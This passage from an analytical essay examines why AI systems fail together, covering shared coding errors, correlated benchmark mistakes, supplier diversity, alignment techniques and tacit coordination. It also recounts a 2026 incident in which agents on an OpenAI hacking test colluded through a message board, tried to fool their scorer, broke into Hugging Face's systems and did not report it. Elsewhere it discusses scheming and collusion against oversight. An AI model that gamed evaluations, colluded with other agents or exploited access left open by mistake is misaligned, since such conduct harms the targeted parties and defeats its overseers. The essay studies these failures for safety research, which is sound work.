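The first term is the probability that both versions fail if their failures are independent. The second is the variance in difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose 10% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on half of those but never on the rest. Each version then fails 5% of the time, so if failures were independent, two versions would both fail 0.25% of the time. The actual figure is 2.5%, ten times as high, even though no team copied another and the versions have no common ancestor.

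In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same program without consulting each other. The program used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million random test cases, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later work traced most of these joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometry.

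Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They gave the original specification to 23 models running in five coding tools and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed 200 preliminary tests. The researchers then ran those 48 programs on a million random cases. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

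Most of these joint failures came from the same geometric mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle can cover them. Programs in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs, so using different languages didn't prevent the mistake. The 429 cases are therefore evidence of a few shared mistakes rather than hundreds of separate ones.

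Voting still helped. The researchers tested every possible group of three programs:

| | Single programs | Majority vote of three |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per million cases | 387 | 131 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |
| Failures of the worst program or group | 10,469 | 419 |

Much of the improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which alone contributed 218 of the 387 average failures. When groups of three failed, they failed on about 416 cases on average, close to the maximum of 419. Voting was therefore good at removing one program's unusual mistakes but nearly useless against the mistake that programs shared. The experiment used only one specification and one program per combination, so the exact numbers might be quite different for other software.

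*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a larger test. Twelve models, mostly small or older ones, wrote programs for 224 programming problems in five languages. About 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance on ordinary tests, and about 72% did on tests of extreme or unusual inputs.

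Nogueira and colleagues also calculated how much a vote among five programs would have improved reliability if failures were independent. Real votes achieved 44% of that gain on average, and only 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Varying the prompts, including asking for unconventional solutions, made almost no difference. The calculation assumes that all tests in a category are equally hard, so Eckhardt and Lee's effect could explain part of the shortfall. The researchers inspected faulty programs by hand and found that even different patterns of failure often had the same underlying cause.

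### Whether language models share mistakes

The broadest evidence on shared mistakes comes from multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used answers from two public leaderboards, Stanford's Helm and one run by Hugging Face. Two accurate models will agree on many correct answers, so the researchers counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

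| | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The chance figure for Helm is one in three because each question has three wrong options. The Hugging Face figure is lower because most of its questions have nine.

Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. Accuracy mattered more than the company on Helm, where agreement was about 5 points higher when one model in a pair was one standard deviation more accurate. More accurate models made more similar mistakes even when they came from different companies. Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, using a measure that also adjusts for accuracy.

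The chance figures assume all wrong answers are equally tempting, which is rarely true. Suppose one wrong option attracts 75% of all mistakes on a question and the other two attract 12.5% each. When two models with nothing else in common both got the question wrong, they would choose the same wrong answer 59% of the time, close to the average Kim and colleagues found on Helm. Tempting options could therefore explain most of the agreement. They can't easily explain why models from the same company agree more, since those models answered the same questions as the others.

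Models may also fail together because the same questions are hard for all of them. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, estimated the difficulty of 27,842 questions and measured how often models failed together after adjusting for it. The median chance-adjusted agreement between models was 0.498, but the median correlation after adjusting for difficulty was −0.018. In a separate test of ten models on 1,500 new questions, a small positive correlation of 0.068 remained.

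This is a self-published working paper, and only about 4% of the possible pairs in the larger comparison had enough questions in common to analyse. A more basic limitation is that the method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question that every model gets wrong because of the same flaw in training counts as hard. Adjusting for difficulty then removes the effect of that flaw as well. A separate measure of difficulty, such as how often people get each question wrong, would be better.

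AI systems can fail together because a question is hard or because they share training. The cause doesn't matter for predicting joint failures. If all of a hospital's AI systems misdiagnose the same rare disease, the patients are equally badly off either way. The cause does matter when choosing a remedy, because buying a model from another company may avoid a training flaw but won't make a rare disease easier to recognise.

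It isn't settled whether better models share more mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that they do, but Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' programs failed in more distinctive ways. The two studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues tested whether two models that both failed gave the same wrong answer, while Nogueira and colleagues tested whether two programs failed on the same tests more often than their failure rates would predict. Kim and colleagues also used multiple-choice tests, which allow far fewer ways to be wrong than writing a program does.

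### Shared models or shared tests

When several models fail the same test, the test itself may be flawed. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, compared 37 models on a hard multiple-choice test and found that every pair chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same answer that was marked wrong. In six of those seven, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct, though Bradley regards such questions as exceptional.

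Test conditions can also cause real failures. When Zinner gave models severely conflicting instructions, joint failures became about 4.3 times as common. The rate of joint failure therefore depends on the models' situation as well as their training, though this result doesn't show how often such conflicts occur in practice.

The same problem affects how we interpret safety incidents. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026 shared a developer, a test environment and a way of messaging each other, so we can't tell from their joint behaviour which of these mattered most. To separate the causes, researchers would need to test models from different developers in the same environment, and the same model in several environments. If unrelated models all misbehave in one badly configured environment and behave well elsewhere, fixing the environment should help more than replacing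 the models. If one model misbehaves in every environment, replacing it should help more.

However, a fault in the environment doesn't excuse the models. A well-aligned agent should not use access that a developer left open by mistake. If many models do so whenever a developer makes such a mistake, the mistake only reveals a disposition they already share.

### Using several suppliers

Buying from several suppliers can reduce correlation, but whether it makes people safer depends on the kind of harm. Suppose the 1,000 agents are divided equally among several suppliers, each running copies of its own model, which has a 1% chance of being misaligned. The next table shows the risks if the suppliers fail independently and if 0.1 percentage points of each supplier's 1% come from a flaw that would affect them all at once.

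| Suppliers | At least 1 agent misaligned | At least half misaligned | At least half misaligned, with a common flaw possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 2% | 2% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 3% | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| 10 | 9.6% | About 1 in 40 million | 0.1% |

Adding suppliers raises the chance that at least one agent is misaligned, because each new model could also fail. A second supplier also doubles the chance that at least half of the agents are misaligned, since either company's failure would be enough. With three suppliers, that risk falls sharply, but adding more helps little if a common flaw is possible, because the risk can't fall below the chance of that flaw. The same floor limits how much averaging can achieve.

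The risk of many systems failing together therefore depends on the size of the common component, which nobody has measured for misalignment. The evidence on ordinary errors suggests that it could be substantial. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a reason to expect this. Two suppliers with different training procedures may still train on much of the same public text and code, build on the same open model, or use the same software tools. Ghanem predicts that direct measures of what two systems share will be a better guide to whether they fail together than their suppliers' names. Ghanem offers no new experiment to support this hypothesis, but it fits the small effect of company that Kim and colleagues found on Helm.

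Diversity can also mean using a worse model. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, groups of five programs from one model gained less from voting than mixed groups but were more reliable overall, at 94% compared with 91%. This may be because strong models had more programs that passed the preliminary tests, so they made up more of the single-model groups. Still, replacing two good models with weaker ones for variety could reduce reliability more than the variety improves it.

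Kim and colleagues simulated how a lack of diversity among models could affect job applicants. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interviews. If the firms' rankings had been random and independent, only 0.3% would have received none. Some of the applicants rejected by every firm may have been unsuited to the job. But an applicant whom the models misjudge has little chance of finding a firm that ranks them higher.

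Several suppliers are most useful when one company's system checks another's. Ghanem adapts Eckhardt and Lee's model to this case. Let b(x) be the chance that one system makes a dangerous mistake in situation x, and t(x) the chance that the checker misses it. The chance that a mistake gets through is

$$E[b]\,E[t] + \mathrm{Cov}(b, t)$$

Suppose an AI system writes insecure code in 10% of its programs, and a checker misses 5% of flaws that someone else has planted. If the checker misses the system's flaws at the same rate, 0.5% of the system's programs will be insecure and pass the check. But if the checker shares the system's blind spots and misses half of the system's flaws, the figure is 5%, ten times as high.

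Kim and colleagues found a version of this problem when they used language models to grade other models. The graders marked many wrong answers as correct because they had made the same mistakes, so they generally overrated models less accurate than themselves. The effect was often larger for models from the grader's own company. These were factual errors, but a misaligned checker might approve a misaligned system's work for other reasons.

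Checkers can also be conventional programs that test code for a particular fault, or mathematical proofs that the fault is absent. Ghanem points out that these don't share a language model's blind spots. They cover only the faults they were designed for, and they can't correct a wrong specification. Within those limits, they are a more dependable independent check than a second language model.

### Using several alignment techniques

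Developers can also try to reduce the 1% by combining several alignment techniques in each system, so that one catches what another misses. Engineers call this defence in depth. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) give an example in which disaster occurs only if ten techniques all fail, and each has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is 1 in 10 billion. If they are perfectly correlated, it is 10%, the same as with a single technique.

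An unlikely common cause can also greatly increase the risk here. If there is a 1% chance of a condition that defeats all ten techniques, the chance of disaster is at least 1%, however unlikely they are to fail together otherwise. A 1% risk is a hundred million times what it would be if the techniques failed independently, though still a tenth of the risk with one technique.

To see how much real techniques overlap, Dung and Mai compared seven of them against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three techniques are cheap and fit easily into current training: learning from human ratings, learning from an AI's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. In their analysis, all three could fail if:

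- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- A model learns to deceive its developers early in training.
- Narrow fine-tuning produces emergent misalignment.
- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than producing it.
- Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

The two techniques based on AI feedback or supervision could also fail if AI systems collude. Combining these three techniques may therefore provide much less protection than their number suggests.

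Dung and Mai see more promise in combining techniques with different weaknesses. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides and a human picks the winner, which could expose a deceptive model. In representation engineering, developers find and alter the internal activity linked to traits such as dishonesty. Dung and Mai judge debate vulnerable to most of the conditions above but not to early deception, and representation engineering almost the reverse. Both could still fail if good behaviour doesn't carry over to new situations. It also isn't clear that developers can make debate work in a leading model, let alone combine it with representation engineering.

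Two more radical proposals appear to have the fewest weaknesses, but both are expensive. One, called Scientist AI, would answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. The other, iterated amplification, has a person split hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems and then trains a better system on the results. Dung and Mai mark iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion in their summary table, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. If the text is right, iterated amplification has four of the seven weaknesses, which would put it well behind representation engineering.

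Dung and Mai stress that their analysis is exploratory. It records only whether a technique could fail under a condition, not how likely the condition is or how often the technique would fail under it. Two techniques that share five weaknesses might fail together less often than two that share only one, if the five conditions are unlikely and the one is common. The overlaps are therefore more useful for suggesting which techniques to combine than for predicting the chance of disaster.

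Shared training methods can reduce the value of using several suppliers. Most leading developers train their models with human or AI ratings, so a condition that defeats this kind of training could affect all of their models at once. Ten suppliers that use the same three alignment techniques may share much of the same risk, even if their models have different architectures. Adding a supplier that uses a different approach to alignment could then reduce the chance of joint failure more than adding another that uses the same techniques, even if the new supplier's model were somewhat more likely to fail on its own.

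## Coordination among AI systems with shared values

AI systems can all fail at once without coordinating. Suppose four agents keep a company's accounts and all overlook the same fraud because they share a blind spot. Each would have missed it alone. Now suppose the agents have made a costly error that will stay hidden only if all four report the same false total. Each might report last year's total because it expects the others to do so. This is tacit coordination, in which agents match their actions without exchanging messages. The agents might also coordinate by messaging each other to agree on a total.

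Blocking the agents' messages would prevent only the explicit agreement. Agents that can guess each other's choices could still coordinate, and the blind spot would remain.

### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling explained tacit coordination in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Suppose two people win a prize if they name the same number from 1 to 100, but they can't communicate. The prize is the same for every number, so it gives them no reason to prefer one, and random guesses would match only 1% of the time. People do much better because many choose 1, 50 or 100. These numbers are focal points, options that stand out so that each person expects the other to choose them.

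The coordination index measures how well a group does at such a task. It is the chance that two randomly chosen members pick the same option. If $m_j$ of the n members choose option j:

$$CI = \sum_j \frac{m_j(m_j-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

In a large group, the probability that two randomly chosen members pick the same option is nearly the sum of the squared shares of the group choosing each option. With ten equally popular options, it is 10 × 0.1² = 0.10. If one option attracts 70% of the group and the other nine share the rest equally, it is 0.7² + 9 × (0.3/9)² = 0.50.

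The index covers pairs, and a task may be harder or easier for larger groups. If 70% of agents favour one option, the chance that ten agents all choose it is only about 3%. But about 700 in a population of 1,000 will choose it, which is enough for a task that needs only a majority.

Agents can use a focal point if they agree on what stands out, even if they disagree on what is good. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa et al., 2026) models this by giving each agent a salience score for every option. Two agents with the same scores will choose the same option, provided there is no tie for first place. If their scores differ, they may choose different options even when they have identical values and would both gain from matching. Agents with different values can still coordinate if learning from similar data has given them the same scores.

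### How well language models coordinate

Aharon and colleagues tested more than 20 language models on 28 questions from an earlier experiment with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. One question offers five times of the week, such as Monday morning and Saturday night. Each question has three versions. In "pick", the player chooses an option. In "guess", the player tries to name a partner's choice. In "coordinate", both players win only if they choose the same option.

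The main comparison pooled seven open models from three families, Llama, Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-oss. When told only to pick, the models matched each other more often than people did. In the other two versions, they were competitive with people in Amsterdam but did clearly worse than people in Nottingham.

Groups drawn from a single family coordinated better than mixed groups. The next table gives their scores, calculated as the coordination index multiplied by the number of options. Random choice would score about 1, and perfect agreement on a question with five options would score 5.

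| Questions | Version | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | Pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam | Guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam | Coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham | Pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham | Guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham | Coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

According to the paper's text, people still beat same-family groups in Nottingham on "guess" and "coordinate". But in the scores for these two families, people beat only the Qwen models, only on "coordinate", and by a tiny margin.

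People and models seem to reach their scores in different ways. In Nottingham, people's score rose from 1.20 when they simply picked to 2.18 when they tried to match a partner. The Llama models' score rose only from 2.21 to 2.50, and the Qwen models' from 1.99 to 2.14. Most of the models' agreement was therefore present even when they had no reason to match, so it came mainly from their being alike.

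Some of this similarity may come from a habit of choosing whichever option is listed first. The researchers shuffled each list of options into three orders and asked each model 30 times per order. Suppose a model always chooses the first of five options, and each order puts a different option first. Two runs would match only when they used the same order, which happens about a third of the time, so the model would score about 1.6 over all 90 runs. That is higher than people scored when picking, even though the model ignored what the options were. In real deployments, copies of a model often receive identical lists, and the same habit would then produce perfect agreement.

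The models did worst when the focal point depended on culture. When asked to give the same answer as a partner, people overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. People also agreed on Florida when choosing from four American states and Ontario, but the models mostly chose the first option. Given five years to choose from, many models picked 1979 because it was the only prime number, whereas people tended to pick 2000.

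A simple instruction removed much of this weakness. When Aharon and colleagues told the models to choose as a person from Nottingham would, the models nearly always chose Saturday night and scored about 4.7 out of 5. The instruction didn't help with Florida. But when told to choose the option most unlike the others, the models nearly always chose Ontario if asked to pick or guess. So an instruction can create a focal point that people wouldn't use. A developer who gives every copy of a model the same system prompt might create one by accident.

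Coordination stayed about the same or got worse when the researchers raised the GPT-oss models' reasoning level from low to medium to high. The larger model often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first item on a shuffled list. At the high level, with the Nottingham instruction, it often chose 1978 because the local football club won the league that year. A long chain of reasoning gives two agents more chances to diverge, which fits Hägele and colleagues' finding that models become less consistent as they reason longer. But the researchers ran this test only on the GPT-oss models, and newer reasoning models may be better at predicting a partner's choice.

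Models that coordinate well with each other may still coordinate badly with people. When the researchers mixed people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B, the "coordinate" score was lower than for people alone, by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. The model and the people often differed in which answers stood out to them.

### The same goal and the same kind of goal

In "coordinate", both players always want to match. Shared values can also put agents in this position outside the laboratory, but only if the values are about the same thing.

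Two agents that both want a reservoir full have the same goal. They rank every possible outcome the same way, so neither has reason to deceive or obstruct the other, and they only need to find a plan and carry it out together. Two agents that each want reward for themselves have only the same kind of goal, and if there is a fixed amount of reward to divide, whatever one gains the other loses.

Copies of one model can be rivals in this way because "my reward" refers to something different for each copy. Flattery can also make them rivals. If one copy represents a landlord and another represents the tenant, and each wants to please its own user, they are on opposite sides of the dispute even though both are at (1,0) in the toy example and the correlation between their departures is 1.

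A high ρ is therefore weak evidence that agents will cooperate. The usual comparisons of models' preferences can't show whether they will, because two selfish models would give the same answers to most questions. A better test would offer a model a choice between a small reward for itself and a larger one for another copy. A model that cares only about the total would give up its own reward, and a selfish model wouldn't.

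Agents can also care partly about each other's success, which reduces what they waste on conflict. In the contest model from earlier, two selfish agents competing for a prize worth 100 spend 25 each. If each agent instead values the other's win at a fraction α of its own, winning rather than losing is worth only 100(1 − α) to it, and together they spend 50(1 − α). If α is ½, they spend 25 in total instead of 50, and if α is 1, they spend nothing.

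Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether models might behave well in training to gain power later. In the usual version, a model pretends to be aligned so that training won't change its goals. Carlsmith also considers AIs that have similar values by default. Such a model may not need to protect its own goals, because the next model training produces will want much the same thing. It could help a later model gain power and still expect to get what it wants.

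Coordination based on shared values requires models to have goals about the world rather than about themselves. A model that wants its own reward gains nothing when its successor gets the reward instead. The models' goals must also match closely enough. *Utility Engineering* found that capable models have similar preferences, but developers intended many of those preferences, and two models could agree on most questions while wanting quite different things if they had much more power.

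Even agents with the same goal can work badly together. They may have different information, make incompatible plans or be unsure whether a partner shares their goal. Shared values remove the reason to cheat a partner, but agents still have to identify their partners and find out what they are doing.

### Bargaining between agents with different goals

Agents don't need shared values to cooperate if they can make a deal. In the contest above, two selfish agents would each gain 50 by splitting the prize, twice what each could expect from fighting over it.

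Agents with unrelated goals may have even more to gain from trade. Suppose a rose-growing agent values a plot of land at 10 and a bank of computers at 2, while an agent that calculates digits of π values the land at 2 and the computers at 10. If each starts with half of the land and half of the computers, each has 6 units of value. If the rose grower trades its share of the computers for the other agent's share of the land, each has 10. Two agents that each grow roses for their own profit can't make this trade, because they value the same things. Agents with unrelated goals can therefore be better trading partners than agents with the same kind of selfish goal.

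Aharon and colleagues also tested a game in which the players' interests partly conflict. In the Bargaining Table, two players sit at different squares on a board with several discs, each worth some points. For each disc, both players secretly name who should have it. If they agree, the player they named gets the points, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of the disc's value. A player who claims every disc therefore risks many penalties. The players can use distance as a focal point by assigning each disc to whoever is closer.

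GPT-oss played roughly in this way against the recorded choices of university students. Across the games, the model and its human partners earned a combined 60.8 points, compared with 51.5 for two people. Two players who both claimed every disc would have lost a combined 41.6 points. With the ordinary prompt, people averaged 18.8 points when paired with the 20-billion-parameter version and 32.0 with the 120-billion-parameter version, while the models' own average stayed near 28.5. The larger model was apparently better at avoiding disputes without giving up its own share.

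James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) asks why states fight when a settlement would leave both sides better off. Two of its answers apply well to AI agents: each side may have reason to misrepresent its own strength, and neither may be able to commit to keeping the deal later. Copies of one model have an advantage with both problems, because a copy can ask what it would do in its partner's position. This may let it predict betrayal as well as cooperation, so it helps the copies reach a deal only if the model is inclined to keep its word.

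Scatter in agents' goals also increases the number of deals they have to make. Ten agents with different goals form 45 pairs that might need to reach an agreement, and 1,000 agents form 499,500. A market or a trusted coordinator would avoid most of these separate negotiations, but someone must set it up and the others must accept it.

Writers on AI safety disagree about how much protection people get from playing different AIs against each other. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that this wouldn't keep sufficiently advanced AIs under control, because they could coordinate by reasoning about each other's code. Eric Drexler argued in *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022) that people can make collusion unreliable by using many systems with different knowledge and objectives, limiting communication between them and avoiding repeated interactions.

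Yudkowsky and Drexler could both be right about different systems. Yudkowsky's argument requires agents that can predict each other well from their code, and no agents in the coordination experiments come close to doing this. Different goals probably do make it harder for current models to work together. Drexler's conditions are also hard to meet. A company fails to meet most of them if it runs thousands of copies of one model on similar tasks and the copies can exchange information.

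### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was in roughly this position in July 2026, when its agents attacked Hugging Face. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the required way. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some of them set up a message board in the process. The roughly 1,200 agents that used it exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

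Roughly 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on one unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as comparable in scale. The incident therefore can't show how agents from several developers would have behaved.

Most agents of the same kind never joined the attack. Tens of thousands stayed off the board, and about 500 of the 1,200 on it took no part, although some of those had probably stopped running before the attack began. But agents in a position to join rarely refused. Of the 533 already active on the board, more than 90% quickly took part.

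A shared model and similar tasks were therefore not enough to produce a joint attack. The agents that joined had also found a way to communicate. This comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because agents with impossible tasks were more likely to look for help and so to find the board. Still, it fits the view that the messages led agents with a shared tendency to cheat to work together.

#### What the agents wanted

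According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would score them. They already had a way to produce correct answers, but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their records and reject any answer obtained by cheating. METR used AI agents to analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping other agents. An agent could have several motives, and the researchers had no time to check the classifications in detail.

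These motives don't require a shared final goal. Each agent had its own task to pass, so their goals were similar but separate. A general method of fooling the scorer would still help all of them, and one agent's success wouldn't reduce another's score. Their interests would have diverged if the test had rewarded only the best performers.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Their reasoning often mentioned helping peers or the "collective". METR found only a few cases of explicit trade. It found no sign that agents pursued only their own tasks and left useful work to others, although they preferred work that helped themselves.

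The agents' concern for each other apparently affected their behaviour, but it was limited. The sacrifices were often small, since several of the volunteers believed they had already ruined their own chances and had little left to lose. Other agents also pressured them. One agent that still expected to pass withdrew from a risky experiment because the likely benefit to others didn't justify the danger to its own score.

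Training may also explain some of the cooperation. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces messages between agents back to May 2026, when agents in training began leaving requests for missing files. The research model was in training while an earlier message board existed. One researcher told METR that agents had learned to collaborate in certain settings. The agents may have accepted requests from other agents out of a learned habit, regardless of what either side valued.

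#### How similarity helped

The attack relied on messages, so it was not tacit coordination. But similarity between the agents seems to have made their messages easier to understand. Agents often understood very short notes that should have been unclear without more context. METR suggests this was because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Some conventions also appeared more than once. For example, two agents separately thought of a personal mailbox, and the second attempt caught on.

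Despite their similarity, the agents had to work out how to coordinate. One agent did much of the early organising and sent about 10% of all work assignments while it was active. Agents still duplicated work, overwrote each other's files and mistook one agent for another. They developed rules for reserving and vetoing actions, and at least 19 agents eventually began signing messages to prove who had sent them. In one case, an agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object before going ahead with a plan.

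Messages between agents could spread restraint as well as misconduct. One agent asked the others whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first dropped the idea. Such cases were uncommon, and ethical objections rarely changed what agents did.

A search of the agents' records found that between three and six agents considered alerting people, and none tried. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it. If the 1,200 agents had decided independently, and each had even a 1% chance of reporting, at least one report would have been almost certain. But the agents were near-copies of one another, and they also shared the failure to report.

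METR's researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the records because there were far too many to read. They warn that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and that they can't rule out deliberate deception, although they found no specific case of it. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack, so it may have shared some of the participants' blind spots. This problem affects the counts of agents and messages less than the accounts of motive, which depended on the model's judgement of what other agents were thinking.

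## Whether moving away from a narrow target is dangerous in itself

An AI agent that shares no flaws with other agents and never works with them could still be dangerous if the intended values are so narrow a target that missing them in any direction leads to disaster. In that case, it would not help that different agents miss in different directions.

Real values presumably have many more dimensions than the two in the toy example, and small errors add up across them. Suppose values have d independent features, each with a random error of standard deviation 0.1. An agent's typical distance from the target is then 0.1√d, because the squared errors add. This distance is 1 for 100 features and 10 for 10,000, but an auditor who checked one feature at a time would see equally small errors in both cases.

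With 100 features, about 95% of agents are between 0.86 and 1.14 from the target, and fewer than one in ten trillion are within 0.5. Yet the average of 1,000 such agents is typically only 0.03 from the target, so nearly all of the squared distance in the distance identity is scatter. The clustering of individual distances around 1 depends on the features moving independently. If one underlying trait moved all 100 together, 38% of agents would be within 0.5 of the target.

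### Random changes near the target

In 1930, the statistician Ronald Fisher used the same geometry to work out how often a random mutation helps an organism. The organism's n traits are a point in space, and the best combination of traits is the target. A mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random direction. If z is its current distance from the target and θ is the angle between the mutation and the direction of the target, the new squared distance is z² + r² − 2zr cos θ. The mutation therefore helps only if cos θ is greater than r/2z. In many dimensions, cos θ is roughly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n, so the chance that a mutation helps is

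$$P \approx 1-\Phi\left(\frac{r\sqrt{n}}{2z}\right)$$

With 100 traits and a step of 0.1, the chances are:

| Distance from target (z) | Chance that a random step helps |
|---|---|
| 2 | 40% |
| 1 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 16% |
| 0.25 | 2% |
| 0 | 0% |

If fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose changed a model's values at random, it would be more likely to worsen a well-aligned model than a badly aligned one. But one such change would do little damage. On average, a step of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the squared distance from the target wherever the model starts, so a model at distance 1 moves to about 1.005. A hundred unchecked steps would add 1 to the squared distance. A developer who tested every change and kept only the improvements would move the model towards the target, as natural selection does in Fisher's model, but improvements would become rarer as the model got closer.

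Fisher assumed that an organism's fitness depends only on its distance from the target. It's much less clear that human welfare depends on an AI system's values in this way.

### When distance becomes harm

Suppose human welfare is ½ln x + ½ln y, where x and y are the amounts of two goods, and there is one unit of resources to divide between them. The best division is half each. An agent that instead gives the goods weights of 0.6 and 0.4 will divide the resources in those proportions. This lowers welfare by about 0.02, which is as bad as wasting 2% of the resources and dividing the rest equally.

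| Agent's weight on y | Loss of welfare | Equivalent share of resources, ideally divided |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.4 | 0.02 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 1.61 | 20% |
| 0 | No limit | 0% |

Moving the weight on y from 0.5 to 0.4 does almost no harm, but moving it from 0.01 to 0, a change one-tenth as large, removes y altogether. How bad it is to lose y depends on whether people can do without it. If welfare were ½√x + ½√y, an agent that ignored y would still achieve 71% of the best possible welfare.

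With more features, the loss depends on how they combine. If d goods share the weight equally and an agent misjudges each good's weight by about 10%, the loss is about 0.005 however many goods there are, because each one matters less as their number grows. But if the value of the future is a product of d factors, and an error of 0.1 in any one feature multiplies the total by 0.995, the loss grows with the number of features the agent misjudges.

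| Features | Typical distance | Value kept if the features share the weight | Value kept if each feature is a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 1 | 99.5% | 61% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 99.5% | Practically 0 |

*No Easy Eutopia* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, favours treating a future's value as the product of its factors. A future can then score well on most factors and still be far from the best one. Ten factors at 80% each give a total of about 11%, and a single factor at zero makes the total zero. Forethought applies this to societies run by people too, even those that all their members approve of, since a society may be making a moral mistake that nobody has noticed.

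A future can fall far short of the best without being a disaster. Forethought's *Better Futures* presents the rough view that humanity will probably survive this century but end up with a future less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. If the best feasible future is extraordinarily good, one a tenth as good might still be much better than the present. "Losing most of the value" can therefore describe both this outcome and human extinction, even though the two are very different.

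### The fragility argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known argument for a narrow target in *Value is Fragile* (2009). It has roughly five premises:

1. Human values have many separate parts.
2. There are several parts whose loss, each on its own, would make the future nearly worthless. A mind with every human value except a dislike of repetition might replay one ideal experience until the end of time. A mind that valued the feeling of discovery, but not real discovery, might simply give itself the feeling.
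3. Other minds won't have these parts by default. Boredom may seem universal, because any learner benefits from trying new things. But Yudkowsky expects most goal-maximising agents to explore only as much as is efficient, then mostly repeat the best thing they have found.
4. A mind that lacks one of these parts won't repair itself, because it judges any change to its goals by the goals it already has.
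5. Valuable things come into existence only when an agent that values them acts to produce them.

Yudkowsky concludes that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system that inherits from human morals reliably and in detail. He says the argument relies on about three quarters of his earlier posts, so the essay is more a summary of his position than a proof. He admits that a third example, in which a mind makes real discoveries but nobody is conscious to enjoy them, may not be possible.

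The examples in the second premise all set the weight on something to zero, so they support the last row of the two-good table but don't show what happens in the rows above it. Yudkowsky claims that more than one omission would be fatal on its own, not that every omission would be. Elsewhere he went further and wrote that the value of a future falls off rapidly as an exact definition of worthwhile happiness begins to mutate. That claim is about small errors, so it needs its own argument.

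The fifth premise is too strong. One respondent in the discussion of *On the fragility of values* points out that the modern world produces a great deal of carbon dioxide without trying to. Good things can be by-products too. For example, an AI system that cared only about profit would keep its workers healthy for as long as it needed them. But this protects people only while what they value is useful to the system, so it is a poor safeguard against a system that can replace them.

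### A theorem about omitted features

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of the argument for targets that omit something people value. In its model, the world has L attributes that people care about. Increasing any attribute raises human utility but also uses more of a limited resource, so past a certain point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. People give a robot a proxy goal that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot increases that proxy as far as it can.

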